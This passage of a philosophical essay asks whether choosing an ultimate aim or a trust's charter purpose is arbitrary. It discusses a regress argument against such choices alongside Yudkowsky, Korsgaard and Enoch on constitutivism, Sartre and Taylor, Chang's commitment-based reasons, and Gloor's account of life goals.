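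Premise 2 leaves out the possibility that the choice itself creates the criterion, just as Nozick thought that choosing gives reasons their weights. But the opposite choice would have created a criterion that supported that choice equally well, so a defender of the argument can say that both the choice and its criterion are arbitrary.

Premise 3 is true, but a question that recurs may have an answer each time it is asked. Kate chose surgery because she wanted a career, and she wanted a career because she wanted something to live for. The argument also needs the claim that such a chain of reasons can't go on forever or form a circle. Schmidtz accepted a circle. In his 2008 essay *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky considers an infinite chain and answers that one could still ask why anyone should accept that chain instead of another. The same question applies to a circle.

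That leaves premise 4, which is ambiguous. A criterion that nobody chose is arbitrary in the sense that nobody had a reason for choosing it. But the conclusion is worrying only if relying on the criterion is *unjustified*, and that doesn't follow. You never chose to trust your memory, and you couldn't test it without remembering the results, but you may still rely on it until you have grounds for doubt. Schmidtz similarly held that people need a reason to reject an unchosen end but not to have one.

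A critic may reply that memory is a special case, because people's memories of the same event mostly agree, while their ends often differ. If the founder had grown up among scientists instead of in poverty, she might have found K as natural as she now finds H. This worry is fair, but it is stronger in some cases than in others. Someone born in 1300 would have believed that the sun goes round the earth, but that doesn't cast doubt on modern astronomy, because astronomers have evidence that doesn't depend on their upbringing. The founder may have no such evidence about H and K. Her upbringing should therefore trouble her more when she chooses between those two than when she rejects the pebble trust, which she would have rejected with either upbringing.

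### A starting point that nobody chose

Yudkowsky responds to the regress with an example in which a train is heading for a child on the tracks. Pressing a button will pull a string, which will flip a switch and stop the train. You should press the button because you should flip the switch, and you should flip the switch because the child should live. If someone asks why the child should live, you could say that she may become a great scientist, but that raises another question. You also can't stop anywhere you like. For example, a mugger might tell you that you should hand over your wallet because he should have your money.

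He answers that "should" stands for something too long to write down. In a simple machine built to save children, it would be a label for whatever leads to a child surviving. For a person, it stands for an enormous computation about whether people survive, are happy and control their own lives, and about much else, including which moral arguments would persuade her. Everyone uses this computation all the time, though no one can state it. If being happy is part of what "good" stands for, then asking why it is good to be happy is like asking why 4 = 4.

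Yudkowsky thinks rightness is a property that people compute and can be mistaken about, so wanting to do something doesn't make it right. He imagines people whose brains automatically see the remainder when they divide a group of objects by five. They would see 17 stones as "remainder 2" and be correct, although nothing attached to the stones makes them correct. If someone slipped you a pill that made you want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because "right" refers to a particular computation and not to whatever your brain is doing at the time.

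Evolution produced this computation without anyone selecting it, and Yudkowsky does not think evolution deserves trust. But he thinks people can examine any one of their intuitions using the rest, so they need not either obey them or throw them all out. If a man says that interracial marriage must be wrong because it disgusts him, Yudkowsky would answer that no rule requires people to obey their intuitions, and that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent.

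In a companion essay, *Could Anything Be Right?*, he recalls believing when he was younger that he knew nothing about morality, because evolution had shaped all his intuitions. He now thinks this was inconsistent. Someone who really knew nothing about morality would have no reason to expect careful thought to reveal more about it than a Ouija board. And the idea that evolution is a poor guide to morality is itself a moral intuition. The same reply works against premise 4. Anyone who asserts it is applying a standard, roughly that people shouldn't rely on what they haven't justified. They presumably started out with that standard, and if premise 4 is true, they are relying on it arbitrarily.

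So it seems impossible to choose a goal without starting from something given, and failing to do so is no fault. But the reply doesn't show that all starting points are equally good, or that they all lead to the same goal. A mind that wanted only paperclips would run a different computation, and Yudkowsky accepts that no moral argument would move it. He has more hope for agreement among human beings, whose minds are alike, though he admits that the extrapolation may be only partly coherent. Carlsmith points out that different ways of idealising a person may produce different values, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting agreement.

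This computation also doesn't help the founder much in choosing between H and K. She was already using it when she decided that breadth and durability matter and that counting pebbles doesn't. If everything she cares about, taken together, still fails to rank H and K, consulting it again won't give her a ranking.

### Whether agency has an aim of its own

Christine Korsgaard offers a starting point that doesn't depend on anyone's upbringing. She holds that acting has a built-in aim, which every agent has just by being an agent. In her view, to act is to constitute oneself or, roughly, to make oneself into a unified person who is the author of what she does. She argues that this requires following Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

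Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains why views of this kind, known as constitutivism, appeal to people worried about a regress. We can ask why we should follow almost any norm, and the answer usually appeals to another norm. But if being subject to a certain norm is part of what it is to act, an agent can't sensibly ask whether to follow it.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, replies by comparing agency with chess. The aim of checkmate makes some moves correct, but if the building is about to collapse, you have no reason to make the correct move, because you have no reason to be playing. Enoch then imagines a "shmagent", who closely resembles an agent but lacks whatever aim agency is supposed to involve. Korsgaard can tell the shmagent that it doesn't count as an agent, and the shmagent can answer that it doesn't mind. Enoch concludes that the aims of agency bind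 only someone who has a reason to be an agent, and that this reason has to come from outside agency.

Constitutivists answer that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that a chess player can step away from the board to consider whether to go on playing, but anyone considering whether to go on being an agent is still exercising agency, because considering reasons is part of what agents do. Even a person deciding whether to end her life is looking for a good enough reason. A shmagent who joined the argument would therefore be an agent.

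Silverstein defends constitutivism too, but he thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word for agency, since people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. Giving up agency on purpose does take one more action, but leaving your office also takes an action in your office, such as standing up, and you can still leave. He also reports Enoch's objection that what people can't avoid usually has no bearing on what they should do. If you are falling from a great height and can't stop, it is pointless to ask whether you should be falling. Silverstein relies instead on the claim that questions about reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view, so that none remain for a shmagent to ask.

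There may be a simpler reply. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. Similarly, a mother has reasons to feed her child whether or not she had a good reason to become a mother. This seems right, and it is another point against premise 4, because it means that people can have reasons that come from what they are, even if they didn't choose to be that way.

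Even if constitutivism is true, it is unlikely to settle the founder's choice. She would be fully an agent whether she signed the charter for H or for K. Korsgaard's principle might serve as a fixed condition by forbidding a purpose that required the trustees to deceive people. But Ferrero notes that some critics think the features of agency are too thin to yield any substantive principles. It is hard to see how those features could rank hardship against knowledge.

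### Sartre's student

Some philosophers think no standard can make a person's choice for her, so they would not look for a better starting point. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do, even if moral truths exist independently of us and we know many of them. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that if a great light in the sky announced that pain is better than happiness, people who obeyed it would still be making their own decision. One can reply that it is irrational to believe you ought to do something and then not do it. That may be so, but anyone who accepts this relies on a norm of rationality, and the regress argument applies to that norm too.

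Jean-Paul Sartre reached a similar conclusion in his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, using the example of the student that Broome later discussed. The student wanted to join the Free French to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his mother lived only for him, and his leaving might plunge her into despair. Sartre considered what could guide the student. Under Christian teaching he should love his neighbour, but that could mean his mother or the men he would fight beside. Kant said never to treat anyone merely as a means, and the student risked doing that whichever way he chose. He couldn't check whether he loved his mother enough to stay, because only staying would prove it. He could ask a priest, but some priests were collaborating and others were resisting, so in choosing a priest he would already have half decided what advice to get. Sartre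 told him that he was free and would have to invent an answer.

Charles Taylor argued in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977) that Sartre's example of a student torn between his mother and the war undermines the idea that people create their values by choosing. The student is torn only because both have claims on him before he decides anything. If his own choices had created those claims, he could escape the dilemma by cancelling one of them. He could also turn buying an ice cream into an agonising moral conflict just by choosing to. Since people can't do either of these things, they don't choose everything that matters to them.

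Taylor is right about the claims, but Sartre is still partly right, because the claims bind the student without settling which comes first. Taylor thinks the student can reflect further on how he understands his life, and that some ways of describing it are truer than others. He might discover that what he called loyalty to his brother was mostly a wish to get away from home. But he might also reflect honestly and remain torn. If he then goes to Britain, his choice is arbitrary in the sense that he had no reason to prefer going to staying, but the need to resist the occupation still justifies it. Sartre was wrong to suggest that if nothing ranks two claims, the person must have invented whatever importance they have.

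### Reasons made by commitment

Chang's view lies between Sartre's and Taylor's. She agrees with Taylor that people don't create most of their reasons. Surgery saves lives, which gives Kate a reason to become a surgeon whatever she thinks of it. Chang calls such reasons "given". But when the given reasons leave two options on a par, she thinks a person can create a further reason by committing herself to one of them. If Kate committed herself to healing the sick, she would then have more reason to be a surgeon than a musician, while someone with the same talents who committed herself to music would have more reason to play. Chang contrasts people who commit themselves with drifters, who let praise, fear or convenience determine how they live.

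Chang holds that commitment has a role only after the given reasons have run out, so it can't overturn what they have already settled. This is a good answer to many people's first objection, that if Kate can create a reason at will, it seems she could make it right to count pebbles, or to do something cruel, by committing herself to it. The given reasons already favor H and K over the pebble trust, and no commitment could reverse that.

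It is less successful against a second version of the worry, about the options that the given reasons do leave open. Nothing favours committing to H over K. If the founder needed a reason to commit one way, she would be back in the regress, and if she doesn't need one, committing looks very much like picking. Chang can accept that no prior reason favours one commitment and still insist that committing, unlike picking, gives a person more reason for her option than she had before.

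That difference may be hard to observe. A founder who tosses a coin once, signs the charter for K and refuses every later offer that isn't better behaves just like one who has committed herself to K. On Chang's view, only the second now has *more* reason to advance knowledge than to relieve hardship. The view is most plausible for people like Kate, since we tend to think that spouses have reasons to care for each other that go beyond each other's good qualities. But the partner has usually come to rely on the commitment, which may explain those reasons just as well. And if Kate could withdraw her commitment whenever surgery became tedious, her reason would disappear just when she needed it. Chang's account therefore needs commitments to be harder to undo than to make, as those between people usually are.

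### Careers and bales of hay

Choosing an aim in life feels more serious than picking a bale of hay. Kate may lie awake wondering whether surgery would be a terrible mistake. If both choices are arbitrary, why do they feel so different?

High stakes are only part of the explanation, since they are just as high for someone picking a door in a burning building. That person will soon learn whether she picked the right one, but Kate may never find out anything that would show she chose wrongly. Kate is troubled because she has strong reasons on both sides and will lose something whichever she chooses, whereas the donkey loses nothing by leaving one bale.

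Kate's feeling is some evidence that there is a right answer she might miss, since a career can be a mistake in ordinary ways, such as when a person turns out to hate the sight of blood. But she would probably feel much the same if the two careers were incomparable, because she would still be giving up something valuable. She might also feel that way because she has always assumed that such questions have answers. So she can't tell from the feeling whether a better career exists, but it does give her good reason to check before she stops looking.

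The feeling may also reflect what comes after the choice. The donkey can switch bales after one mouthful without inconsistency, but if Kate switched between surgery and music every week, she would have neither career. She has to choose something she can organise years of her life around, so the feeling may be a sensible response to how much depends on her choice, even if nothing ranks the two careers.

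### Different goals for different people

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, describes goals in a way that allows Kate and her musical counterpart to both be right. He defines a life goal as a terminal objective towards which someone has successfully adopted an "optimizing mindset". A person with this mindset tries to protect the objective from change, looks for better ways to achieve it, and cares about it in every part of her life. A doctor who works hard to save lives on the ward but never considers other ways to save them has what Gloor calls a life plan instead.

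Gloor thinks people choose life goals much as they choose how to spend a weekend. Someone deciding between skiing and staying at home imagines both, then adjusts how she sees them until one seems right. She might see the cold as a chance to toughen up if she decides to ski, or as a good reason to stay in if she doesn't. She also has to decide which criteria to use, since there is no official list. Choosing a life goal has more serious consequences, but Gloor sees no reason to expect this method to lead everyone to the same result. If it did, differences in people's characters and experiences would not affect how they should live, which he finds hard to believe.

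Gloor applies this to altruism too. People who want to "do good impartially" still have to decide, for example, whether that means satisfying others' preferences or making their lives go well. These can differ, because an animal activist may prefer helping animals to being happy herself. Gloor thinks both readings are defensible, but he doesn't think altruism can mean just anything. He observes that sorting pebbles has little to do with it on any reading.

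This explains how a choice can depend on the person who makes it without being careless or mistaken. It also fits the regress argument, since Gloor accepts that people bring their own starting points to the choice and denies that this is a defect. The method is weak, though, because someone who is free to redescribe her options until she feels comfortable can talk herself into almost anything. Gloor grants that this freedom makes rationalising easier. He describes a woman with agoraphobia whose life goal is to spend happy moments close to home. She may be comfortable with this goal, but one suspects that she adopted it to cope with her fear. Gloor admits that it is hard to say exactly when a goal is unhealthy in this way and when it is only unusual.

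His account also suits individuals better than institutions. If one sister devotes her life to relieving hardship and the other to advancing knowledge, neither has to persuade the other. But if they found a trust together and can write only one purpose into its charter, they have to decide whose goal to adopt, even if each accepts that the other's is as reasonable as her own.
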